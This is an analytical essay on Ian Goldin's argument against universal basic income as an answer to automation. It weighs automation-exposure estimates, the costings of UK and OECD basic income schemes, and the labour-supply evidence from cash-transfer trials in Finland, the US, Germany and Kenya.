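# Ian Goldin's case against universal basic income as an answer to automation

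## What did Goldin argue, and what did he assume about automation?

Universal basic income (basic income) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. A full basic income is enough to live on, while a partial one has to be topped up with wages or other benefits. The Irish Times' *Basic income for all* traces the idea back at least to Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516. In the 2010s, supporters added the argument that if machines take over a large part of paid work, people will need an income that does not depend on having a job.

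Ian Goldin, professor of globalisation and development at Oxford, argued in the Financial Times in February 2018 that universal basic income was the wrong response to automation, and gave five reasons. He accepted that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots threaten a large share of jobs. Goldin is a former vice-president of the World Bank and was the founding director of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the university, according to the University of Oxford's profile, *Professor Ian Goldin*. His essay relies on the school's research for its numbers.

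Goldin described the supporters of basic income as "otherwise disconnected billionaires, trade unionists and others". A year earlier, Sage and Diamond (2017) had noted in *The case against Universal Basic Income* that Benoît Hamon, the French Socialists' presidential candidate, had put it at the centre of his campaign, and that Britain's Labour Party had promised to investigate it with advice from Guy Standing, who had long advocated it. Trials were running or under discussion in Finland, the Netherlands and Scotland. Sage and Diamond attributed its popularity to four problems it was supposed to solve, listing automation first.

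### The essay

The Irish Times reprinted Goldin's text as *Five reasons why universal basic income is a bad idea*. Goldin began by warning that at least one job in three is vulnerable to automation, and that routine work in factories, offices and call centres is the easiest to replace. He cited Oxford Martin School research estimating that over the next 20 years machines could replace up to 47% of US jobs, around 40% of jobs in the UK and Europe, and a higher share in many developing countries, including China.

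Goldin warned against taking comfort from earlier industrial revolutions, which ended with more and better jobs. "This time is different," he wrote, in both pace and reach. He argued that new jobs were appearing more slowly than old ones were disappearing, and that many were worse, with gig work and short contracts replacing full-time careers. He also argued that the places most exposed to automation are far from the booming cities, and that high housing and commuting costs stop people from moving to where the work is. Poverty therefore becomes concentrated in the places left behind, and he thought the political effects were already visible.

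Then come the five reasons:

1. A basic income that paid for a modest but decent life would be unaffordable even in the richest societies, unless governments raised taxes steeply or took money from areas such as health and education.
2. Moving money from targeted benefits, such as those for unemployment, disability or housing, to a payment for everyone would leave the neediest with less.
3. Work gives people meaning, status, skills and friends as well as an income, so rewarding people for staying at home damages social cohesion.
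4. Help for those who are able to work should lead them back into work and society, and a basic income weakens the incentive to take part.
5. Basic income offers corporate and political leaders a panacea, and so lets them postpone a discussion about the future of jobs.

The objections about cost and about the poor don't depend on automation. The objections about cohesion and incentives assume that there will be jobs for people to go back to, which fits poorly with the essay's opening. The more jobs machines take, the less it helps to tell displaced workers that work is good for them, so the strength of these objections largely depends on what the 47% figure means.

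### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

The number comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Carl Benedikt Frey studies technology and work, and Maike Osborne is a machine-learning researcher. They used O*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. They matched it to official employment figures for 2010, which gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, about 97% of US employment.

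They first labelled 70 occupations by hand, together with a group of machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about.

Frey and Osborne needed a rule to classify the other 632 occupations. They reasoned that three kinds of ability would remain hard for machines for a decade or two, and they chose nine O*NET ratings to measure them. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

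Frey and Osborne then used the 70 labelled occupations to train a statistical model of how the nine ratings relate to the labels. The model gives each occupation a hidden "automatability" score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f). A score of zero means 50%, and a large positive score means close to 100%. To test the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.89.

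Finally they ran the model on all 702 occupations, classing those with a probability of automation above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of employment, medium-risk for 19% and low-risk for 33%. By their job count, the high-risk group came to about 65 million jobs.

The test score measures how well the model reproduces the labels people gave it, not whether those labels were right. Frey and Osborne conceded that one can tell whether they were right only after machines have actually taken over an occupation. The experts had labelled waiters as safe, for example, but the model predicted the opposite. *Automation and the future of work* (2018), by Osborne and Frey, counted this as a success for the model because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had opened in 2016, though one chain is thin evidence about an entire occupation.

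### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

The study measured automation exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks machines could technically do. It did not forecast job losses. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," Osborne and Frey wrote in that same 2018 article, two months after Goldin's essay appeared. They said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would go, or how fast. *Preparing societies for the future of work* (2026), from the Oxford Martin School, which Goldin once directed, also describes the figure as an estimate of technological capabilities, not a prediction of how many jobs would disappear or when.

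Goldin overstated the 47% estimate less than many people who quoted it, since he wrote "up to" 47% and "could be replaced". But he made the time frame more definite. *The Future of Employment* refers to an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", while Goldin wrote "the next 20 years". His British figure also looks a little high. Autonomy's fact sheet *Automation and the future* gives Frey and Osborne's corresponding estimate for the UK as 35.4%.

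Goldin's argument is weaker where it moves from jobs being exposed to automation to the total number of jobs shrinking. Frey and Osborne argued that machines destroy jobs by doing the work more cheaply, but also create them, because lower prices leave people with more to spend and firms move into industries where productivity is high. In the past, job creation had outweighed job destruction. Their 47% figure covers only destruction, and only among jobs that existed in 2010. It therefore cannot support Goldin's claim that new jobs arrive more slowly than old ones disappear, and his essay offers no other source for it.

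Osborne and Frey used history to make their estimate look ordinary. More than 40% of the American workforce farmed in 1900, and less than 2% does now. They suggested that someone making the same estimate in 1900 would have got a similar figure. This is close to the reassurance Goldin told his readers not to accept. But the 2013 paper also contained some support for his view. Frey and Osborne thought that people had kept their place in the economy by learning new skills, and that this would get harder as computers moved into cognitive work. They also cited research showing that demand for skilled labour had been falling for a decade while the supply of graduates kept growing. So there was a case for "this time is different" in 2018, but it rested on the limits of retraining, and Goldin's own recommendations included retraining.

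### Lower estimates

Other economists doubted that so many jobs were even exposed to automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers do, because two people with the same job title may do quite different work. They found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. They argued that scoring whole occupations overstates the risk, since an occupation labelled high-risk often still contains many tasks that are hard to automate. A later OECD study, also based on surveys of individual workers, put the share at 14%.

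Osborne and Frey defended their figure. They pointed out that the 9% study included workers' sex, age, education and income in its model, so it rated a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades. Those traits seem irrelevant to whether a machine can do the job. Osborne and Frey also doubted that truck drivers' work differs much from one driver to another, and argued that firms simplify tasks in order to use a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 worked on different soils and in different weather, yet nearly all of them ended up with tractors.

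Frey and Osborne's point about the taxi driver is a good one, but their case against the OECD study's 14% figure was weaker. Part of the disagreement is about where to set the cut-off for risk. The OECD study put 14% of jobs at a risk above 70%, and another 32% at a risk between 50% and 70%. If the cut-off is lowered to 50%, its share of exposed jobs becomes 46%, almost the number Goldin used. Frey and Osborne's model produced more extreme ratings, with most occupations either "nearly certain" to be automated or "nearly safe", based on 70 hand-made labels. A later working paper, *Behind the headline number*, re-examined the method and advised readers not to rely on Frey and Osborne's "predictions", a word the two had already rejected.

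For Goldin's argument, the range of estimates matters more than which one is right. A government that expects 9% of jobs to be automatable can consider retraining schemes, while one that expects 47% has to consider the whole system of wages and benefits, which is the level of change that supporters of basic income argue for. Goldin used the 47% estimate but mostly recommended policies that keep people in work.

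### What Goldin said before and after

In a talk in March 2014, while he still ran the Oxford Martin School, Goldin said that "47% of future jobs will be taken by machines", according to *The Future of Machine Intelligence* on his website (Goldin, 2014). By 2018 he had changed "will" to "could". Almost all of the 2014 claim goes beyond the study, which dealt with existing jobs and with what machines could do.

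In 2019, Goldin turned to poor countries in a BBC article, *Will AI kill developing world growth?* He repeated the estimates of jobs at risk from automation (about 40% in Europe, almost half in the US, more in developing countries) but extended the period to "the coming decades". China, Thailand and Vietnam had begun to catch up with rich countries by offering cheap labour, and he worried that if robots undercut that labour, other countries could not later do the same. Call-centre and back-office work that companies had outsourced to India, South Africa or Morocco was already under threat. He allowed that AI might create as many jobs as it destroyed, but expected the new ones to cluster in certain parts of the rich world.

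This is a better argument than the one in the Financial Times essay because it doesn't depend on the total number of jobs falling, only on new jobs appearing in the wrong places, as he had already argued about the towns left behind. He also noted that some experts hoped AI would spread benefits the way the mobile payment service M-Pesa had in Kenya, where more than 60% of people used it, but he thought it was too early to tell.

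*The impact of technological change on developing countries* (2020), the description of his research project at STIAS, a South African institute for advanced study, is even more cautious: "Very little is known about the jobs of the future". This is hard to reconcile with his confident 2018 statement about new jobs being fewer and often worse. His view of basic income did not soften. In November 2020 he told The Irish Times that rich people might use it to normalise automation and to abolish existing welfare supports.

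### The premise in late 2026

The technology has advanced faster than Frey and Osborne expected, and in a different direction. They thought computers would mainly replace low-paid, low-skilled work, and placed lawyers, scientists, engineers and mathematicians at low risk. The O*NET description they quoted lists "developing new principles" as part of a mathematician's job. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. Anyone who repeated the 2013 exercise today would have to relabel many of the "safe" occupations.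 Goldin's high estimate of exposure has therefore held up better than the 9% estimate.

So far, the predicted job losses have not appeared across the economy. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America (December 2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is roughly 5,000 a month, and the total is about 0.15% of the jobs in Frey and Osborne's data. Goldman's economists think AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, while construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

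The count is incomplete, because companies decide whether to blame AI for a layoff and nobody records the graduates whom firms never hired. Hiring had stalled by November, so the second gap may be the larger one. Still, job losses on the scale of 65 million would be hard to miss. They may not have happened partly because only a quarter of US businesses use AI at all, according to Census Bureau figures in the same Fortune article.

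Frey himself is now sceptical about AI's economic effect. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argued that AI's promoters would be lucky if it matched even the short productivity burst of the 1990s and 2000s. He thinks AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided, not that the technology is weak. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour ought to be climbing steeply, and he does not expect that.

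Some forecasters expect much more drastic change soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and employment can hold up for years while capability advances quickly, as it has since 2013. But Frey and Osborne's reassurance about the other half of the workforce rested on creative and social skills that machines lacked. An AI of the kind these forecasters describe would have those skills, and a displaced worker would then find it much harder to know what to retrain for.

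## Would a basic income be unaffordable and leave the poor worse off?

Goldin's first two reasons are that a basic income would be unaffordable and that it would leave the poor worse off, and arithmetic can settle much of both. In The Irish Times version of his essay, he predicted "ballooning deficits" and complained that when equal payments replace targeted benefits, "Billionaires get a little more."

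### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a government pays everyone an amount B each year and finances it with a flat tax at rate t on all income. Someone who earns Y receives B and pays tY, so their net gain is B − tY. They break even at an income of B/t, gain if they earn less, and lose if they earn more.

If the average income is M, a tax at rate t raises tM per person. That has to cover the payment B, so t = B/M. A basic income worth 25% of average income therefore needs a 25% tax on everyone's income, before the government spends anything on hospitals or schools. If those and other services take another 25 points, the total tax rate is 50%.

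Take five people whose incomes average 40,000. The government pays each of them 10,000 and taxes all their income at 25%.

| Income | Payment | Extra tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | +10,000 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | +5,000 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | +2,500 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 | −2,500 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | −15,000 |

The gross cost, the sum of all payments, is 50,000. But the two richest people pay back more than the 10,000 they each receive, and the two in the middle pay back part of theirs. The net cost, which leaves out the money people pay to themselves, is only 17,500, the amount that moves from the top two to the bottom three.

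Supporters usually quote the net cost and opponents the gross cost. The net cost is the better measure of how much some people give up for others, but the gross cost determines the tax rate, which affects everyone's decisions. The person on 20,000 is 5,000 better off but keeps 25 less of every extra 100 they earn.

A billionaire with a taxable income of 10 million would pay 2.5 million in tax and receive a basic income of 10,000. Billionaires would come out ahead only if the money came from somewhere else, such as cuts to other people's benefits, or if their wealth grew without producing taxable income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes the general point that an equal payment to everyone does not by itself change the variance of incomes, so the effect on inequality depends on how the government pays for it.

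### What a full basic income would cost

A basic income would increase deficits sharply only if the government borrowed to pay for it. If it raised taxes instead, as Goldin recognised it could, affordability would depend on how much they had to rise.

Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, costed a payment of £8,040 a year for each adult and £4,020 for each child, which would bring a couple up to the official poverty line. The gross cost is £472 billion a year. Subtracting the tax that recipients pay towards their own payments leaves £139 billion, and also subtracting the existing benefits that the payments could replace leaves £45 billion, about 2% of GDP. They estimated that 54% of families would gain and that the share of families in poverty would fall from 17.9% to 5.0%.

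That looks affordable, but the figure depends on a 50% income tax on everyone who gains from the scheme, starting from the first pound they earn. The basic rate in Britain was 20%, plus National Insurance contributions. At 50%, a single person breaks even at about £16,080 (£8,040 divided by 0.5). A lower rate would raise the break-even point, make more people net recipients and increase the net cost. Some people who also receive housing benefit would lose over 85% of each extra pound they earned. Widerquist and Arndt didn't model whether people would work less at such rates, or decide which taxes on the better-off should raise the remaining £45 billion. A person living alone would still be about £2,700 below the poverty line.

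Some supporters of a basic income agree with Goldin that large payments would be too expensive. In November 2017 the political scientist Bo Rothstein attacked a British basic income of £800 a month that would replace all means-tested benefits. Malcolm Torry, then director of the Citizen's Income Trust, a British group that promotes debate on the idea, accepted in *Universal Basic Income* (Torry, 2017) that such a scheme would be "unsustainably expensive". Rothstein's figure is only about £130 a month more than Widerquist and Arndt's.

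### The OECD study

Goldin's second reason rests on research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which published the results in a May 2017 brief, *Basic Income as a Policy Option* (OECD, 2017). Browne and Immervoll (2018) gave the full account in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*. They used EUROMOD, a computer model that applies each country's tax and benefit rules to survey data on real households, to compare the 2015 rules with a basic income in Finland, France, Italy and the UK.

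Their basic income went to everyone below retirement age and replaced most working-age benefits, including unemployment benefit, social assistance, family benefits and early-retirement pensions. They also abolished tax-free allowances and taxed the payment itself. They started with a payment equal to each country's minimum safety-net benefit, then raised or lowered it until the reform was budget-neutral, meaning it needed no added borrowing.

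| Country | Monthly payment per adult, after tax | Poverty line, single person | Poverty rate before and after | Gini coefficient before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 7% → 8% | 24.1 → 24.3 |
| France | €456 | €909 | 6% → 9% | 28.3 → 27.8 |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 13% → 13% | 32.5 → 32.2 |
| UK | £230 | £702 | 10% → 15% | 32.0 → 31.8 |

The poverty line here is half the median household income. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all the income).

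Goldin was right about poverty in three of the four countries. In the UK, 7% of people in working-age households fell into poverty and only 2% climbed out. He also wrote that basic income would raise inequality, but in the same study inequality fell slightly everywhere except Finland. Poverty could rise while inequality fell because many of the gains went to middle-income households that had received little or nothing before. The losers included early retirees, people on generous unemployment insurance and lone parents with low incomes. Some poor people gained too, especially in the UK, where many families don't claim the means-tested benefits they're entitled to.

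Goldin's summary also differs from the study on which benefits a basic income would replace. He included targeted payments such as disability and housing benefits, but Browne and Immervoll let disabled people keep any higher amount they already received and kept housing benefit for tenants, because they expected hardship otherwise. Poverty rose even under this gentler reform, which strengthens his case against replacing everything. His assumption that existing benefits go to the neediest is fairly accurate for the UK, but much less so for Italy, where Browne and Immervoll found that working-age benefits are not targeted on the poor.

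The study also supports his point about cost. Even these payments, at half the poverty line or less, required extra tax revenue of 2% of GDP in Italy, 5.6% in France, 6.1% in the UK and 10.2% in Finland. Most of that revenue came from abolishing the tax-free allowances, so people would have got part of it back as basic income.

These results concern a budget-neutral basic income that replaces most existing benefits. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, qualified them after Immervoll presented them there in June 2017, saying in *The OECD and the problems of basic income* that the outcome depends on the model of basic income and on what else changes in the benefit system.

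### A smaller payment, with benefits kept

Per Kurowski (2018) answered Goldin in a letter to the Financial Times. He thought Goldin had misunderstood how large a payment many supporters want. He wrote that it should be enough to help people get out of bed and "reach up to the gig economy", but not enough to let them stay in bed. He also argued that targeting enriches the people who control it, whom he called "redistribution profiteers". He guessed that the poor in Venezuela, his home country, had received less than 15% of what an equal division of the oil revenue would have given them.

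The first point is a fair answer to a critic who priced only a payment that people could live on. The second applies poorly to the countries Goldin was discussing. Kurowski gave no source for his 15%, and a government handing out oil money is very different from one paying disability benefit under published rules. Administration takes between 1% and 6% of social spending in Europe, according to Eurostat figures that Browne and Immervoll cite. The bigger problem with targeting in Europe is that some eligible people never apply, and an automatic payment would fix that.

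Torry has worked out the small version in most detail. He found that his institute's earlier schemes, which abolished means-tested benefits, made some poor households worse off, as he explained in *Some Lessons from the Recent UK Debate about Universal Basic Income*, Torry (2018). So in later schemes he kept those benefits and counted the basic income as part of a household's means. The main scheme in *An update, a correction, and an extension, of an evaluation*, Torry (2018), would pay £63 a week to adults aged 25 to 64, with smaller amounts for younger adults and pensioners, and raise child benefit by £20 a week per child. To fund this, it would abolish the tax-free allowances, charge National Insurance at 12% on all earnings and add three percentage points to each rate of income tax. The government would still be £2 billion a year short.

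In his simulation, poverty (defined here as income below 60% of the median) fell from 12% to 8%, and child poverty fell from 14% to 6%. Average income rose by 22% in the poorest tenth of households and fell by 5.3% in the richest tenth. Only 1.6% of households in the bottom fifth lost more than a tenth of their income, though 8.2% of disabled individuals did.

These results answer Goldin's second reason, at least for this kind of scheme and if people behave as before, as the model assumes. But Torry's reforms also raise child benefit. That increase must account for a good part of the fall in child poverty, and a government could make it without paying adults a basic income.

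Two later schemes show how much the financing matters. Both come from *Two feasible Basic Income schemes for the UK* (Torry, 2022) and pay £65 a week. The first raises tax rates and adds £10 a week to child benefit, and the richest tenth lose 6.6% of their income. The second leaves tax rates alone and turns the allowances into cash. The richest tenth then gain 0.35%, because people with incomes above £125,140 have already lost their income tax allowance and have none to give up. The fifth to ninth tenths lose slightly. Goldin's remark about billionaires is correct for this second scheme, though poverty still falls from 15.5% to 13.1%.

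Paul Spicker objected that every basic income scheme so far was expensive and made some poor people worse off. Torry replied on the website of the Citizen's Basic Income Trust that if even one scheme avoids these problems, they are not objections to basic income itself. His argument works against the claim that basic income must always hurt the poor, which is roughly what Goldin wrote. It doesn't answer Spicker's other question, whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A scheme that avoids Goldin's objections must also be able to do what people want basic income for, which in 2018 was largely to deal with automation.

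### Starting small and building up

Guy Standing accepted that the payment would begin small. Standing (2019) pointed out that British taxes came to 35% of GDP, compared with an EU average of 40%. He added that the 209 main tax reliefs cost over £400 billion a year, though he conceded that a government could not easily recover all of that. He discussed a New Economics Foundation proposal to replace the personal tax allowance with £48 a week as a possible first step. Levies on land, pollution and data would then build a national fund whose returns would pay a growing dividend. In *UBI improves lives, enhances freedom and is a matter of social justice*, Standing objected to gross-cost figures because they ignore the money that the tax system takes back from the better-off.

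The five-person example shows that the clawback argument is right, but paying 50 million adults £48 a week would cost about £125 billion a year. At a 4% return, the fund would need more than £3 trillion to cover that, well above Britain's annual GDP. Until it reached that size, most of the money would have to come from taxes or from closing tax reliefs. The £48 is also about a third of the OECD study's poverty line for a single person.

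### Paying for it out of automation

Automation could make a basic income more affordable by making countries richer. If the average income in the example rises from 40,000 to 70,000, a payment of 10,000 needs a tax of 14% instead of 25%. But if what people consider a decent income rises in proportion to the average, the payment has to rise too, and the tax goes back to 25%.

Seth Benzell and Victor Ye built a model of the world economy, with 17 regions and workers of three skill levels, to see whether the gains from automation could compensate the losers. In *Well-designed UBI can make automation welfare-improving for all US workers*, they simulated an American basic income that starts at $250 a month in 2025 and reaches $650 in 2050. In *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*, they explain that the government borrows to pay for it for the first 20 years and then uses a progressive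 income tax. Their plan therefore deliberately includes the deficits that Goldin feared.

The programme costs up to 5.1% of GDP a year, while automation at its historical pace raises American GDP by about 5% in 2050. Young low-skilled workers end up roughly 10% better off than with automation alone, but that only makes them as well off as if the automation had never happened. Middle- and high-skilled workers are still better off after paying higher taxes. These results make a good case for compensation, but the programme would not come close to freeing anyone from the need for a job.

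In a newer version, *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) made automation ten times faster and added $5,000 a year to existing American benefits. The bottom 76% of earners gained considerably when income or consumption taxes paid for it, and GDP was 2–3% lower by 2050. When one country alone tried to pay for it with corporate tax, businesses left and every group was worse off, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to tax the companies that own the machines. If a country imports its AI, much of the profit also goes abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the UK and the EU in that position and concludes that they need almost the opposite policies to the US. In its simulations, governments with adequate taxes stay solvent, while those that promise a basic income on too narrow a tax base end up with runaway debt.

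Models produce different long-run results even without such extremes. In *Universal Basic Income*, Daruich and Fernández (2024) found gains for older people but large losses for the young and for future generations, partly because a basic income affects how children acquire skills.

### What a displaced worker would get

Under Torry's 2018 scheme, a single person without children who earns £25,000 a year receives a basic income of £3,276. This almost exactly replaces the lost tax allowances, but the higher tax rate costs £750, so the worker is slightly worse off while employed. If the worker loses the job to automation, the basic income continues at £63 a week, but it replaces only about 13% of the old salary. It also counts as income for means-tested benefits, which reduces them. In Torry's simulation, the average claim for out-of-work benefits falls by 68%, so for many unemployed people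 the basic income largely replaces money they would have had anyway.

The £63 helps more if the worker doesn't claim means-tested benefits, or can't because a partner earns too much. It is then extra money, and nobody has to apply for it. Browne and Immervoll also thought a modest payment on top of existing benefits might be desirable if the aim was to share the gains from technology, but warned that it would no longer provide much income protection on its own.

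*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains that a basic income raises the income floor but doesn't reduce the loss from losing a job, because employed and displaced workers receive the same payment. Severance pay and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, reduce the loss directly because they go to people who have lost a job or pay. A full basic income would raise the floor much further. At Widerquist and Arndt's £8,040, the same worker would have about a third of the old salary to fall back on, in return for the 50% tax rate.

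## Would a basic income draw people out of work and harm them?

Goldin thought a basic income would be a mistake even if a government could afford it. In The Irish Times version of his essay, he blamed social decay on separating income from work, and pointed out that crime, drug use and broken families are more common where unemployment is high. He also feared that a basic income would guarantee "a lifetime of dependence".

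Goldin's argument here depends on two claims, that people who receive a basic income would work less and that not working harms people even when they have money. If recipients kept working, a basic income couldn't harm them by drawing them out of work. If they worked less but were no worse off, the main cost would be lost tax revenue.

### Goldin and Smyth

Goldin and Lúí Smyth, of the campaign group Basic Income Ireland, appeared on an Irish podcast about basic income in July 2019. The Journal's *What would change if the government gave everyone in Ireland €200* set out their views. Smyth's group proposed paying everyone €192 a week in place of jobseeker's payments, illness benefit and the state pension. He complained that the existing system discourages work. In his example, someone on €200 a week of unemployment benefit who takes a part-time job paying €100 gains nothing, because they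 lose €100 of benefit. With a basic income, they would keep the full payment when they took the job. He also thought that workers who could afford to refuse a job would be "in a much stronger position" to demand better conditions, retrain or try something new.

Goldin replied that promoters of basic income were "trying to excuse unemployment". He argued that paying people to stay at home leads to alcoholism, drug abuse, suicide and divorce, and he borrowed the economist Angus Deaton's phrase "diseases of despair". He said state support should be "a leg-up to work, not a payout to stay at home".

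"Paying people to stay at home" describes the unemployment benefit in Smyth's example better than it describes a basic income. Herwig Immervoll, co-author of the OECD study on poverty, also told The Journal that a basic income could reduce the disincentive that arises when people lose benefits by working. But a basic income also makes it easier to live without a job. People with more money tend to take more free time, which economists call an income effect. Economists can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger.

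### How much less people worked

Researchers have tested this by comparing people who received regular payments with similar people who did not.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month | 2 years | No significant change in days worked in the first year |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 3.9 percentage points fewer in work; about 1.4 hours a week less |
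| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | Same share in work; 1.3 hours a week less, not statistically significant |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages, about 5,000 people | $0.75 a day | 12 years | Total work unchanged after about two years |

The Finnish trial tested the trap Smyth described. The payment equalled the minimum unemployment benefit, so people who stayed unemployed were no richer than before, but those who found a job kept the payment. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated that this lowered the participation tax rate for full-time work (the share of a new wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits) by 23 percentage points. Recipients also no longer had to look for work, as the economic research institute VATT explained in *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce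 any sizable short-term employment effects*.

Neither change made much difference. The 95% confidence interval in *Removing Welfare Traps* runs from 2.3 fewer days of work a year to 5.4 more. The official *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* later found that recipients had worked six days more than the control group over one year. But by then the government had brought in new rules for unemployed people, known as the activation model. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health acknowledged in *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) that this made the results harder to interpret.

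The Finnish trial produced neither the drop in work that Goldin would have expected when the state stopped making people look for jobs, nor the return to work that Smyth would have hoped for from a much better financial incentive. The two effects may have cancelled each other out, and the trial can't separate them.

The American trial is a better test of the income effect, because the money came on top of what people already had. According to Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. White (2025), in *From innovation to inequality*, wrote that 3,000 people received $1,000 a month, but that was the total number of participants.

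Vivalt and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the payments lowered the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week, and their partners reduced their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, job searching or self-improvement.

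This is the best evidence for Goldin's claim that people would work less, but it is poor evidence for a lifetime of dependence, since most recipients worked and more had jobs at the end than at the start. *Key Findings*, by OpenResearch, which ran the study, reports that employment among recipients rose from 58% on enrolment, during the pandemic, to 72% by the end. In the control group it rose from 59% to 74%.

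Those figures also show why a trial needs a control group. Without one, researchers might have credited the cash for the 14-point rise in recipients' employment. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (September 2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which supports cash payments, concluded from more than 40 American pilots that cash strengthens employment, but it combined randomised trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) considered randomised trials separately and found that the average effect across 30 of them was a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share of people employed.

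That average is a reason not to treat the 3.9-point fall as settled, but only four of the 30 trials had at least 500 recipients. Results also depend on how researchers measure employment. In the OpenResearch trial, surveys showed a fall of 2.2 points and employers' reports to the state showed 6.6, and the 3.9 figure combines the two. Trials that rely on surveys could therefore miss part of the effect, although employers' reports leave out gig work and much self-employment.

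The German trial, reported in *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), found no effect on the share of people in work, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the American trial. With 107 recipients, the German trial could rule out only effects larger than about five percentage points in either direction, so a fall of 3.9 points would also fit its data. The estimated drop in hours is almost the same in both countries. The German participants lived alone and mostly had jobs already, so the trial gives little information about parents or the long-term unemployed.

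Neither trial supports Smyth's hope that cash would help people find better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients' spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer on average, but they found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality and could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 60 cents. In Germany, recipients changed employers no more often than the control group and sent fewer job applications.

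The results were different in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised 44 villages payments for 12 years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared them with 100 villages that received nothing. Recipients did less paid farm work and spent more time on their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their net revenues nearly doubled. This is close to the opposite of what Goldin feared, but 85% of households had gone hungry at some point in the year before the trial, and many people lacked the money to open even a small shop. The American recipients also became more interested in starting a business, but did not start significantly more.

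### Three years and a lifetime

No trial has paid everyone in a rich country, and none has promised anyone a basic income for life. People who know the money will stop after three years have a good reason to keep their jobs. Kenya offers some evidence on whether the length of the payments matters, because some villages were promised the same daily payment for only two years and others for longer. Total work did not fall in either group. That is reassuring, but a payment that covers basic food in a Kenyan village provides little evidence of how people in Dallas would respond to a permanent income.

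A bigger gap is that recipients in the American and German trials did not face higher taxes to fund them, because donors paid. Under a national scheme they would, and the full basic income costed for Britain needs a 50% income tax on everyone who gains from it. VATT noted that the Finnish trial improved work incentives more than any realistic national policy could. A permanent, tax-funded basic income would therefore probably reduce work by more than these trials suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

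Smyth could fairly answer that the trials were also too small to test whether a basic income gives workers more bargaining power. One employee with an extra €1,200 a month can't do much to improve conditions in a factory, but a whole workforce with a secure income might. Bernhard and colleagues warned that effects across a whole economy are hard to predict. In Kenya, where everyone in a village received the money, wages for hired workers rose. Banerjee and colleagues attributed this mainly to greater demand for labour, and only partly to villagers being less willing to do that work.

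The same limit applies to social cohesion. Goldin worried about communities where many people have no jobs, and a trial that spreads 1,000 recipients over 19 American counties can't create such a community.

### Does not working harm people who have money?

Goldin supported this claim by pointing to the condition of places with high unemployment. When a factory closes, workers lose their wages, some of those who can leave do so, shops lose customers, and local services lose tax revenue. Any of these changes could increase drug use or crime. Illness and addiction can also cause people to lose their jobs. Places with more unemployed people also receive more in benefits, so payments and social problems would rise together even if the payments did no harm.

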